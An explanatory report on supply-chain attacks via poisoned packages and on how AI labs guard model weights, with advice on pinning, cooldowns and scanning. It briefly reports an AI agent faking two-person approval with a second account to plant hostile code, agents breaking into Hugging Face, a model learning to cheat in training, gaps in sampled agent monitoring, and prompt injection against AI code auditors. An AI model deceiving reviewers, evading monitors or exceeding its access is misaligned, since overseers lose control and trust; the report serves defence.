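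GitHub's experience makes TeamPCP's claim about Mistral easier to believe. In May, attackers used a poisoned extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, to copy GitHub's private repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026). TeamPCP then offered GitHub's source code for sale. GitHub said it had no evidence that the attack had affected customer information stored outside its internal repositories (The Hacker News, 2026). GitHub is a Microsoft subsidiary, not an AI lab, but this case shows that a single hostile developer tool can let attackers copy a technology company's internal code in bulk.

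### Credentials, code and data, and weights

There seems to be no public case of an attacker taking a lab's model weights through a poisoned dependency, so the table compares only the two kinds of loss that companies or attackers have reported.

| Case | Credentials | Source code or data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Axios | Mac signing certificate exposed but "likely" not taken | No evidence of loss, according to OpenAI |
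| OpenAI, TanStack | Limited credentials taken from code repositories | None taken, according to OpenAI |
| Mistral | Not specified, but the worm had enough access to publish packages | Some data outside the core repositories affected; TeamPCP claims about 450 repositories |
| Mercor | Not specified | Some sensitive information affected; Lapsus$ claims up to four terabytes |

Stolen credentials do the least lasting harm if the company replaces them in time. This requires knowing everything the malware could read and revoking each key. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, tested some keys from the March campaign in August and found that they still worked, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

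Companies cannot undo the theft of source code or training data. A competitor who reads a lab's training code learns methods that remain useful for months or years. Contractors whose personal data is stolen are in a worse position, since they cannot change their faces or dates of birth. Stolen source code can also lead to further thefts, because developers often leave credentials in it. OpenAI's repositories contained credentials and signing certificates.

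Losing model weights would be more serious for a lab, because whoever has them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. TeamPCP's malware was poorly suited to stealing weights, because it searched automatically for credentials, which are small and easy to send out unnoticed. The Axios malware was more flexible because it gave the attackers remote control of a machine. But at OpenAI the malware ran in a release pipeline and on two employees' devices, where labs do not normally keep weights. The attackers could have used a stolen credential to move closer to the weights, but none of the companies has reported that this happened.

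### Who the attackers were and what they wanted

Security researchers attribute the Axios attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea. SecurityWeek notes that remote control of so many machines could be useful for spying, but that this group is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency and making money in other ways. The total number of victims is unclear, but the security company Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines.

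TeamPCP also seems to be after money. In August, Australian police charged two men in their early twenties, who they allege were "principal participants" in the group, with 14 offences in total. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports a police estimate that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials. The European Commission was among the victims.

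Those credentials are still a risk despite the arrests. CloudSEK cites a July FBI warning that criminals connected to TeamPCP would probably use them long after the original attacks.

Neither group appears to have targeted AI labs specifically. The poisoned releases ran on the machines of anyone who installed them, and the attackers may not have known at first that they had reached OpenAI. The thieves wanted quick money from as many victims as possible, so the outcome is weak evidence of how well the labs' defences would hold up against someone who spent months trying to get into one lab.

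These cases also show that a lab is exposed through much more than its agent frameworks. LiteLLM was built for AI, but Axios and TanStack are general web development tools, which labs use for their apps and websites like any other software company. If OpenAI had carefully reviewed every agent framework and model gateway it ran, it would still have missed both packages that reached it.

### What companies and attackers leave out

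OpenAI, Mistral and Mercor had practical reasons to disclose that they had been attacked. OpenAI needed Mac users to update their apps, and Mistral needed to warn customers who might have installed the hostile kits. Mercor was facing an extortion group that had already published samples of its data. A company that loses source code without its users noticing has much less reason to announce it, so public cases probably overrepresent thefts that customers would notice.

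Police estimate that TeamPCP compromised more than 1,000 organisations, but far fewer victims have been named. If the estimate is right, only a small minority have described what happened to them. The lack of confirmed breaches in the days after LiteLLM's October release is also consistent with victims not disclosing breaches. The fact that a lab hasn't reported a breach is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't compromised.

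Companies that do report attacks are also describing their own failures. OpenAI and Mercor both hired outside investigators, which makes their accounts more credible, but the public still relies mainly on the companies' summaries. A company's finding of "no evidence" of theft is only as reliable as its logs, which may be incomplete or altered by the attackers. In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, the intruder deleted the pipeline's records of the malicious release.

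Attackers have the opposite bias, because a bigger theft brings a higher price and more attention. Incident databases can then repeat their claims as fact. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states without qualification that TeamPCP stole 450 repositories. It also says they contained training data, but Hackread describes the sale offer as being for repositories and source code. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would count an unproven claim as a confirmed theft.

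The public record is least informative about skilled intruders who want to stay hidden. Researchers found these poisoned packages within hours or days because anyone can download and inspect packages on a public registry. An intrusion into a single company's network leaves no public trace of this kind and can last for years. Marriott, for instance, discovered in 2018 that intruders had been in its Starwood reservation network since 2014.

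The lack of any reported weight theft is fairly good evidence that criminals like TeamPCP haven't stolen a leading lab's weights, because they would probably have advertised them for sale. It is much weaker evidence that no government has stolen weights for its own use, because a government would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

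## What stands between a compromised tool and the model weights

An attacker who gets hostile code onto a lab employee's laptop must still get past several barriers to reach the model weights. Each barrier blocks a different step and has its own weaknesses, so labs use them together.

Anthropic has published the most detail. It introduced its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections in May 2025, along with the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers six routes of attack, including the supply chain, and describes a programme of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic designed the controls to stop criminals, corporate spies and most employees, but not governments that specifically target the company or insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

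OpenAI has published less, although it described several changes in August 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers Google DeepMind among others, found that 11 companies' policies address weight security. These policies mostly set goals, so they are weak evidence of which barriers a company has in place.

Some controls are meant to keep hostile code from running. Anthropic's employee devices run only pre-approved programs, which the company says blocks "less sophisticated malware". This probably helps less against a poisoned Python package, because developers need Python on the approved list and the package runs inside it.

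### Narrow credentials

Anthropic gives staff only the access their role requires, which limits what an attacker can open with a stolen login. Systems that contain weights accept logins only from devices the company manages. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adds that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject valid credentials if the request comes from outside approved networks.

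The network check works well against malware that sends credentials to an attacker's own server, as the poisoned LiteLLM releases did. It is much less effective if the attacker works through the infected machine, which may already be on an approved network. An hour is also plenty of time for an automated attack.

Permissions also tend to accumulate, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had apparently granted more standing access than they needed to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges in its research environment.

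### Separate networks

If the office, production and research networks are separate, an attacker who controls an office laptop cannot connect directly to a research cluster. Anthropic isolates systems of different sensitivity from each other. Where appropriate, it also runs automatic tests to confirm that machines that should not exchange traffic cannot do so.

Separation between two networks can fail wherever one service connects to both. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. Anthropic also retired some of its shared services that year. OpenAI now designs its controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service does not open a path to the internet or another internal network.

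A release pipeline crosses these boundaries by design, because it carries developers' code into production. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and developers must sign their changes cryptographically. But a reviewer who approves a new version of a dependency rarely reads all the code in it.

Labs also depend on the companies that host their computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. This seems right, since someone who controls the underlying machines can bypass many of the lab's own barriers. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, but the public cannot see how well they comply.

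The strictest form of separation is a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow work down and planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. Those systems are probably the easiest to isolate because they need little more than a way to receive requests and send replies.

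### Approval by two people

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account therefore cannot get the weights through this process.

Software can confirm that two accounts took part, but not that they belong to two people. In July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to slip hostile code into an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to fake approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the company's own report, describes the case. The attacker in the October LiteLLM incident did something similar with two stolen tokens. Physical keys make this harder because the attacker needs to control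 both people's keys or devices.

Approvers can also stop paying attention, as happens with commands from coding agents. At Anthropic, employees' reviews of these commands seemed weak against even simple disguises. Requests for the weights are presumably much rarer, so approvers may examine them more carefully.

A bigger gap is that training jobs and serving engines read the weights too often for a person to approve each access, so hostile code inside one of these programs can read them without approval.

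### Restricted interfaces to the weights

RAND (2024) points out that most uses of a model do not require full read access to its weights. A lab can therefore put the weights behind an interface that accepts a question and returns an answer but has no command for copying them.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They could use the model, but nobody took its weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

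The interface does not protect the weights if an attacker controls the serving engine behind it. The flaws in copied message-handling code could have given an attacker that control. Encryption has a similar limit, because an ordinary serving engine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI advises encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit.

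Some processors can shield data in memory from the rest of the machine, an approach called confidential computing. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a study of using it throughout model development as a candidate project in February 2026, but the company chose two other projects. Even confidential computing would not protect the weights from a hostile dependency running inside the shielded program.

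### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are harder to steal because they are very large. A lab can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, so that copying them takes a long time and looks unusual. Anthropic describes these limits as more specific to protecting weights than its other main controls, many of which are standard at security-conscious companies.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. The table compares them with a 4-kilobyte file of credentials and 5 gigabytes of source code, about the amount TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral.

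| Speed of outgoing data | Weights (2 terabytes) | Source code (5 gigabytes) | Credentials (4 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 4 seconds | Instant |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 7 minutes | Instant |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 11 hours | 0.03 seconds |

At the slowest speed, the lab has half a year to notice the theft of the weights, and it may have released a better model before the copy is complete. The same limit gives it less than a day to notice the theft of the source code. Any limit that still lets a company work would also let an attacker steal the credentials.

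Research ideas can be smaller still, and they do not have to leave over a network. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can reveal one at a conference. The loss can be serious, because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The paper's main proposed defence is compartmentalisation, which means letting fewer people and systems hold the complete idea.

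Blocking unapproved destinations can protect small files better than limiting the speed of outgoing traffic. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so malware there could not simply send a stolen key to an unknown server. But poisoned packages often run on laptops and in release pipelines, which usually need much wider internet access.

A speed limit on outgoing data also has to apply to the combined total from all the machines. Unless somebody notices the copying, the limit only delays the theft, and it can't stop a person from walking out with a disk. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to its goals, partly because it is building more of its own. The company called its outgoing limits preliminary in 2025 and does not seem to have published the speeds.

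### Monitoring

Monitoring has to catch whatever gets past the other barriers while there is still time to respond. OpenAI, for example, aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system that monitors its models detects worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If a lab took an hour to stop the theft of a 2-terabyte model, a thief copying at 10 gigabits a second would already have the whole file, while one limited to 100 megabits a second would have about 2% of it. Monitoring and limits on outgoing data therefore work much better together than either does alone.

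Anthropic collects security logs centrally, looks for unusual activity and sets traps for intruders. It also uses AI models to review what its AI agents do, but much of this review covers only a sample of activity. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of its two monitors checked 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools.

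The same commentary describes an agent working on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Monitoring did not cover the employee who had started the agent. The agent launched helper agents, one of which deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. An intruder who copied files would have left a much less obvious sign.

### What outsiders have checked

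Anthropic holds certifications under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common security standards that require outside audits. These audits give some assurance that a company follows its stated procedures, but they do not show that the procedures would stop a determined thief. Third parties also audited the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic's ASL-3 report does not describe.

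In the most informative outside test, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. There seems to be no comparable published test of the company's limits on outgoing data or its two-person approvals.

Anthropic's August report lists ten controls that protect weights and attaches caveats to six of them. Anthropic withholds the caveats from the public version and does not identify the six controls. This is a reasonable precaution because the details could help an attacker, but without them outsiders cannot judge how large the gaps are. Anthropic says publicly that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet reliably stop the most capable state attackers.

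### Why research strains the barriers

Serving a finished model is predictable, since the same program runs for weeks, connects to the same few systems and rarely needs new software. But a researcher testing an idea from a new paper may need an unfamiliar package, direct access to the weights and dozens of short experiments in one afternoon. If the cluster blocks internet access, the researcher can't download the package from it. A restricted interface may hide the parts of the model the researcher wants to study, and requesting an exception takes time.

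Labs therefore tend to grant exceptions, which attackers can also use. In 2025, Anthropic's list of unfinished security work included reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

Stricter rules have delayed research, raised computing costs and drawn staff away from other work. OpenAI reported that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still on hold in mid-August 2026. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers also moved from model training to security and safeguards.

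At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to meet its safety standards, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Both labs now accept large delays for safety and security, but much of the recent tightening came only after their models had become good at hacking.

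### A deployer with no weights to lose

Most of these barriers matter much less to a company that deploys rented models, because its worst loss is usually its customers' data and control of its cloud accounts. Limits on outgoing bandwidth do little to protect either. A database with 2 kilobytes on each of a million customers is 2 gigabytes, which would take under three minutes to copy at 100 megabits a second.

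Limiting what credentials can access and where systems can connect is more useful. A deployer's model gateway needs to contact only a few model providers and internal services, so the company can block all other connections with little inconvenience. This would be much harder on a lab's research cluster, where people's needs change daily.

The model provider can sometimes detect attacks too. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or API key against that customer's own systems, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. A deployer that asks its provider to keep no records may lose this protection.

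A deployer that runs a public model on its own servers has little reason to guard the weights, because anyone can download them. If it has trained the model further on private data, the new weights are worth protecting, though the loss would normally be much smaller than a frontier lab's.

### Sabotage without theft

Hostile code in a training pipeline could change a model without copying anything. It might alter the training data, the way the pipeline scores the model's answers, or the saved weights. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because no data has to leave. Two-person approval might not either, because a training job already has permission to write the weights.

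RAND's 2024 work on model weights covers only theft and copying, not tampering. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal treats both theft and malicious modification of weights as reportable "critical safety incidents".

Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's replies come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless error. The prototype could detect that someone had swapped or altered a model after training, but not that someone had sabotaged the training itself, because the lab would have approved the sabotaged weights.

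Code review covers some of that earlier stage. People at Anthropic review most of the important code used directly in model development, and a Claude model checks proposed changes for security flaws and for effects that do not match their stated purpose. Research code reaches the main shared codebase less consistently, so these checks may miss some of it. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, partly to detect manipulated training.

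There seems to be no public case of an attacker altering a frontier lab's model through a compromised package. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because sabotage may leave no trace except a subtle change in the model's behaviour. Accidents show that unwanted changes can get into training unnoticed. In 2026, Anthropic found that several misconfigurations in its own systems had caused some training runs to train on models' written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

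A lab that discovers sabotage can repair the model, but it cannot take back stolen weights. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat, and resumed from an earlier saved version. The same remedy could work after an attack if the lab knew when the tampering began and had a saved version from before then.

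## Checking, pinning and delaying dependencies

To avoid installing hostile code, a company can check the outside code it uses, control which versions its builds accept (pinning), and wait before accepting new ones. These methods work best together, because a scanner for known flaws usually misses a new poisoned release, while pinning blocks that release but can leave a known flaw in place for months.

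### Listing the components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of every component in a piece of software. A tool compiles it from the project's dependency files or the finished program and records each component's name and version. The list is most useful when somebody announces a flaw or a poisoned release, because a company with current lists can search them for the affected version, even among indirect dependencies. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who describe Google's approach, compare an SBOM to a list of ingredients and warn that it is not yet a complete solution.

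Dependency files can leave out software that the code uses, and lists based on those files will miss it too. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of 51 agent frameworks, found 54 cases of one framework relying on another. In 40 of them, the source code used the other framework but the dependency files did not mention it.

A listed component may also never run. After the worm poisoned Mistral's Python package in May, LiteLLM told users that its own code never loaded the package, so the malware could not start there. A search for the package's name could still have raised a false alarm.

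Ordinary lists also omit much of what an agent depends on. *AgentFlow* (2026), which maps agent programs from their source code, argues that security reviewers need to see what an agent can do with its parts, as well as a list of them. Tool servers are especially hard to list. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use such servers. Of these, 85.2% kept their list of servers in a file, but developers had no standard name for it, so a scanner cannot just search for a single filename.

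### Scanning for known flaws

A scanner for known flaws compares the list of components with databases of published flaws and produces alerts, which often include the version that fixes each flaw. GitHub's Dependabot does this for code stored on GitHub and can also propose the update.

Such a scanner cannot find a flaw that nobody has published. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 890 flaws in packages used by 52 open-source language model projects. Half had gone undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. Scanners also miss a poisoned release until somebody reports it.

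Scanners also raise many alerts that do not matter. A program can contain a flawed component without ever running the flawed part, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that it is often impossible to be certain whether the program runs it.

The number of alerts has itself become a problem. From 8 December 2026, GitHub will turn off Dependabot alerts for most repositories with no activity in the past year, according to its *Dependabot alerts will pause on inactive repositories* (2026). The company says that flaw discovery and alert volume are growing quickly. Owners can turn the alerts back on, and probably should for any software still in use, since code unchanged for a year may still be running on a server.

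### Scanning for hostile code

Scanners for hostile code examine the package itself and return a warning or a verdict. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes some tools that look for suspicious features in the code and others that look for warning signs such as installation scripts or a maintainer's expired web domain.

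A scanner can miss hostile code if it examines the wrong copy. In March, the hostile LiteLLM code was in the packages on PyPI but not in the project's GitHub repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, points out that an audit of the repository alone would have found nothing wrong. It recommends comparing the packages of the most important dependencies with their source code, but acknowledges that some of its measures do not scale to hundreds of packages.

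Warnings can also come too late. The security company Socket's notice of LiteLLM's October release, *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised to Steal Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026), is time-stamped 13:41 UTC, about two hours after the package appeared and 18 minutes after PyPI had quarantined it. Socket may have detected the malware earlier, but a company that relied on public notices would have had no protection while the package was online.

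False alarms are hard to avoid because hostile releases are rare. Suppose a company takes in 1,000 new package versions a month and one in 10,000 is hostile. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless versions would raise about ten false alarms a month. A hostile version would arrive about once every ten months, so staff would have to clear roughly 100 false alarms for each hostile version.

Manual audits are more thorough but cover only the versions examined. After the March attack, LiteLLM's staff checked the last 20 versions by hand and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed them independently, according to Dholakia and Jaff. Neither found any sign of compromise. Customers then knew which versions they could safely return to, but the audits could not protect them from the October release.

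### AI models as auditors

An AI model can read unfamiliar code and explain what it does, so it can help with work that used to need a specialist. Willison (2026) describes how a researcher used Claude to investigate the March attack on LiteLLM. Claude examined a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container, confirmed that it was malicious, and suggested the address for reporting it to PyPI.

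This probably saved time when it mattered, but the researcher already had a reason to be suspicious. Picking one malicious package out of thousands of ordinary ones is much harder, and a single success does not show how often a model would succeed or how many false alarms it would raise.

Majeed and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a simpler task, sorting repositories by type, such as MCP applications, tool servers and documentation. Its answers matched their own for 65 of the 68 repositories they checked. It found 19 of the 21 applications and did not wrongly label anything else as one. That is accurate enough to help a company draw up an inventory, but the company would still need other checks because the model missed about one application in ten.

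An AI auditor is also exposed to prompt injection, since a hostile package could contain a comment telling the model to report that the code is safe. The auditor should therefore have no valuable credentials, and a clean report from it should not be enough to approve a package.

### The risk from scanners themselves

As the Trivy compromise showed, a scanner can expose a pipeline's credentials. A company can reduce this risk by running scanners in a separate job that has no publishing or signing keys. It can also allow the scanner only to read code, and pin the scanner itself. A second scanner may catch what the first misses, but if it has access to the same keys, it gives attackers another way to reach them.

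### Pinning by hash

A company pins dependencies with a file, usually called a lock file, that lists one exact version of each package. The safest kind also records a cryptographic hash of each package file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's content. The installer then rejects any package file that does not match its recorded hash.

These files quickly become too long to manage by hand, so software has to write them. When Willison (2026) used pip to lock two packages, the resulting file, including all their dependencies, was 519 lines long.

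Pinning a dependency by version number alone gives weaker protection than pinning it by hash. A PyPI release can contain several files, and developers used to be able to add new ones long after publication, so someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). There were no confirmed attacks of this kind on PyPI users. Hashes also protect against files added in the first 14 days, and they would have protected pipelines from the altered Trivy tags.

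Pinning does not check whether the chosen version is safe. If a developer updates the lock file while a poisoned release is online, every later build will try to download the same poisoned file. Pinning also keeps known flaws in place until someone updates the lock file.

Updates can be especially difficult with agent frameworks because they change so quickly. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that 23.53% of technical obstacles were directly related to version dependencies. For example, Microsoft's AutoGen adopted a new design in version 0.4 that was incompatible with version 0.2. Teams that postpone such updates face a larger job later, perhaps when they urgently need a security fix.

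Ordinary lock files also do not cover the models an AI system uses. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that such systems need an equivalent file that pins all their parts. A saved model has no version number that indicates whether an update will behave like the previous model. A company can keep its own copy of an open model, but it has to trust the provider of a rented model not to change it.

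### Private mirrors

A private mirror sits between a company's machines and the public registries, and serves only the package versions that staff have approved. This also protects developers who forget to pin their dependencies, if the company blocks direct downloads from the public registries.

A mirror's protection depends on how carefully staff approve new versions. A mirror that automatically copies the newest version of every package will copy poisoned releases too, and may keep serving them after the public registry has removed them. If approval is slow, developers who need a package today will look for a way around the mirror.

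### Minimum release age

In package managers, a minimum release age is often called a "cooldown". Willison tested one in pip with a tool whose newest version was three days old. With the minimum set to four days, pip installed the previous version.

#### An illustration of the risk

Suppose a company's builds fetch the newest version of a package *k* times a day at random moments, and a poisoned release stays online for *T* minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so on average *kT*/1440 builds will fall in that period. The chance that at least one does is

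1 − exp(−*kT*/1440).

The table applies this formula to the three attacks described earlier. The results are illustrations, not measurements of how many companies were affected.

| Builds per day | Microsoft, November (39 minutes) | LiteLLM, October (104 minutes) | LiteLLM, March (152 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| 20 | 42% | 76% | 88% |
| 50 | 74% | 97% | 99% |

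Real builds cluster in working hours, and LiteLLM's October release appeared around lunchtime in Europe. The risk for a busy European company was therefore probably higher than the table shows. Using saved local copies of packages would lower that risk.

A seven-day minimum age eliminates the risk from any malicious release that is caught within a week. If a release stays online longer, the rule shortens the dangerous period by seven days. For example, a poisoned version that stays online for eight days could reach the company only on the eighth day.

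Most known attacks are much shorter than that. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. A seven-day delay leaves more time for slow detection than a one-day delay, which would have stopped the attacks in the table.

#### Urgent fixes

The rule's most serious drawback is that it also delays security fixes. Attackers exploited one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, so a company that waited seven days to install the fix would have been exposed for most of a week. Nesbitt, and mcollina in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, describe several ways that developers of package tools have dealt with this problem.

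| Tool | Delay | How an urgent fix gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot (update proposals) | Three days by default | Security updates skip the delay |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | One day by default since version 11 | The user exempts named packages |
| npm (JavaScript) | Optional | The user exempts named packages |
| uv (Python) | Optional | The user sets a different rule for one package |
| Bundler (Ruby) | Optional | The user sets the delay to zero |
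| Hex (Elixir) | Optional | The delay ends automatically if the installed version has a known flaw |
| Cargo (Rust) | Experimental | The user requests one exact version |

The automatic exceptions used by Dependabot and Hex are the most convenient, but they work only if someone has published a notice of the flaw. A fix released without a notice has to wait like any other update. Manual exceptions avoid this problem but require somebody to spot the fix. Cargo's seems the tidiest manual method, because it lets through one version and leaves no exemption that people might forget to remove.

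Exempting trusted publishers from update delays is risky because a publisher's good reputation offers little protection against a poisoned release. VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours but skips the delay for a few publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

#### Relying on others to find the malware

Companies that delay updates depend on someone else to discover any malware in them. Critics say that if everyone waited a week, the malware would go unnoticed for a week.

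This is partly right. LiteLLM's March release came to light when it crashed a user's machine, but security researchers raised the alarm in October and November. They can inspect a package as soon as it appears, without waiting for victims, so a delay gives their tools time to work. It also seems unlikely that everyone will wait, since many projects still install new versions immediately.

Nesbitt compares the delay to the way Linux distributions handle software. In Debian, for example, new packages usually spend two to ten days in an "unstable" collection before moving to the next one. But distributions also have people who review packages, whereas a minimum release age only gives others a chance to review them. Foma (2026), a blog written by an AI agent, warns that an update proposed on the fourth day can look as if Dependabot has approved it, even though it has only waited.

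#### Attackers who wait

An attacker can also make malware that stays inactive until the delay has passed. Tanaka and colleagues recount that in the XZ Utils case of 2024, an attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before planting a backdoor. Foma reports that GitHub says its own delay does little against such long-term schemes.

No length of delay fully solves this problem, so companies still need narrow credentials and separate networks. But waiting is also risky for attackers, because a stolen publishing token may stop working and researchers have longer to find the hostile code. A delay works well against the criminals behind most of the recent attacks, who wanted credentials quickly.

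#### Gaps in enforcement

Some versions can get past a minimum-age rule. The documentation for Renovate, another update tool, warns in *Minimum release age* that a package manager may add an indirect dependency that Renovate has not checked, and recommends setting the rule in the package manager too. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) reports that Ruby's Bundler lets through any version without a publication date, including those from some older private registries. A company that uses both a private mirror and a minimum age should therefore check that the mirror passes on the dates.

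Settings can also fail without anyone noticing. npm counts the delay in days and pnpm in minutes, so a developer who copies the number 7 from npm to pnpm gets a delay of seven minutes instead of seven days. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that an old version of pnpm ignored the delay setting in one attack on the Nx project. The latest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if they find a setting they do not recognise.

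### Removing dependencies

The surest protection against a poisoned package is not to install it. To decide what to remove, a company needs a list of its software's components and some evidence of which ones the software uses. *ADK Arena* found eight cases in which an agent framework declared a dependency on another framework but never used it. Removing such a package takes almost no work and eliminates its risk.

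Rarely used packages are also worth checking. Liu, Hu and colleagues found 482 Python packages across the 52 projects they studied, and 60.1% of the packages appeared in only one project. Fewer people are likely to notice a problem in an obscure package, although attackers also gain less by poisoning it.

Mozilla.ai's guide suggests replacing LiteLLM with the company's own product, any-llm. Any-llm's developers publish it without a long-lived token, but LiteLLM's developers now do the same, and a new gateway would hold just as many keys. A company that uses only one provider could instead remove the gateway and connect directly, though it would have to build its own budgets and logs.

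A company's own code can have flaws too, and no outside researcher will look for them. Removing a dependency therefore makes most sense when the package is unused or saves only a little work. For complex tasks such as encryption, a well-maintained outside library is usually safer than one written in-house.

### What projects do in practice

Few agent frameworks pin most of their dependencies. *ADK Arena* examined 1,223 dependency entries in the 51 frameworks and found that 35.0% named an exact version, while 25.5% set no limits at all. Developers often have good reason to allow a range of versions, because a framework has to work alongside other packages, and they leave the final choice to the company that installs it. But the March attack on LiteLLM showed that many users do not pin versions either.

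The frameworks also share many dependencies. For example, 38 of the 51 require pydantic, a library for checking data, so a poisoned release of pydantic could reach all 38.

AI coding tools may make pinning less common. *VibeGuard* (2026) says these tools often add dependencies with loose version limits and may not create a lock file, but it does not report how often this happens.

Dependencies with known flaws are common in the projects Liu, Hu and colleagues studied. Of the 52 repositories, 30 had a file listing their dependencies, and about three-quarters of those included at least one version with a known flaw. Only 17.3% of the 52 had merged any change related to a vulnerability. These figures probably overstate the problem in current commercial systems, because many of the repositories contain research code and their average year of creation was 2021. Listing a vulnerable version also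 does not prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Until recently, few projects set a minimum release age. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that 135, or 9.2%, had adopted one by the end of April 2026. The most common delay was seven days. Of 75 projects that adopted one purely for security reasons, 43 did so after an automated checker warned that the setting was missing. None of the 135 had dropped the delay entirely by the end of the study.

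Those results suggest that defaults and automatic warnings change behaviour more than general advice does. In July, GitHub made a three-day delay the default for Dependabot (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026), so coverage should now be far higher than 9%. But the default applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes. It does not protect developers who install packages by hand or builds that always fetch the newest version.

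Published component lists (SBOMs) are also uncommon. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping lists up to date, and cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with SBOMs. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) describes an earlier search that found only 186 GitHub repositories providing them. Another study extracted 78,612 different lists from a huge archive of public code, but that figure counts individual files, and one project can publish a new list with every release. Neither figure is specific to AI projects, and companies may keep private lists that these searches would miss.

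### What is known about the labs' own checks

AI labs reveal little about how they audit outside code. OpenAI, for example, disclosed only after the Axios attack that it had no release-age rule. A 2024 paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended that AI developers track training data as well as code, but it is too old to show what Google does now.

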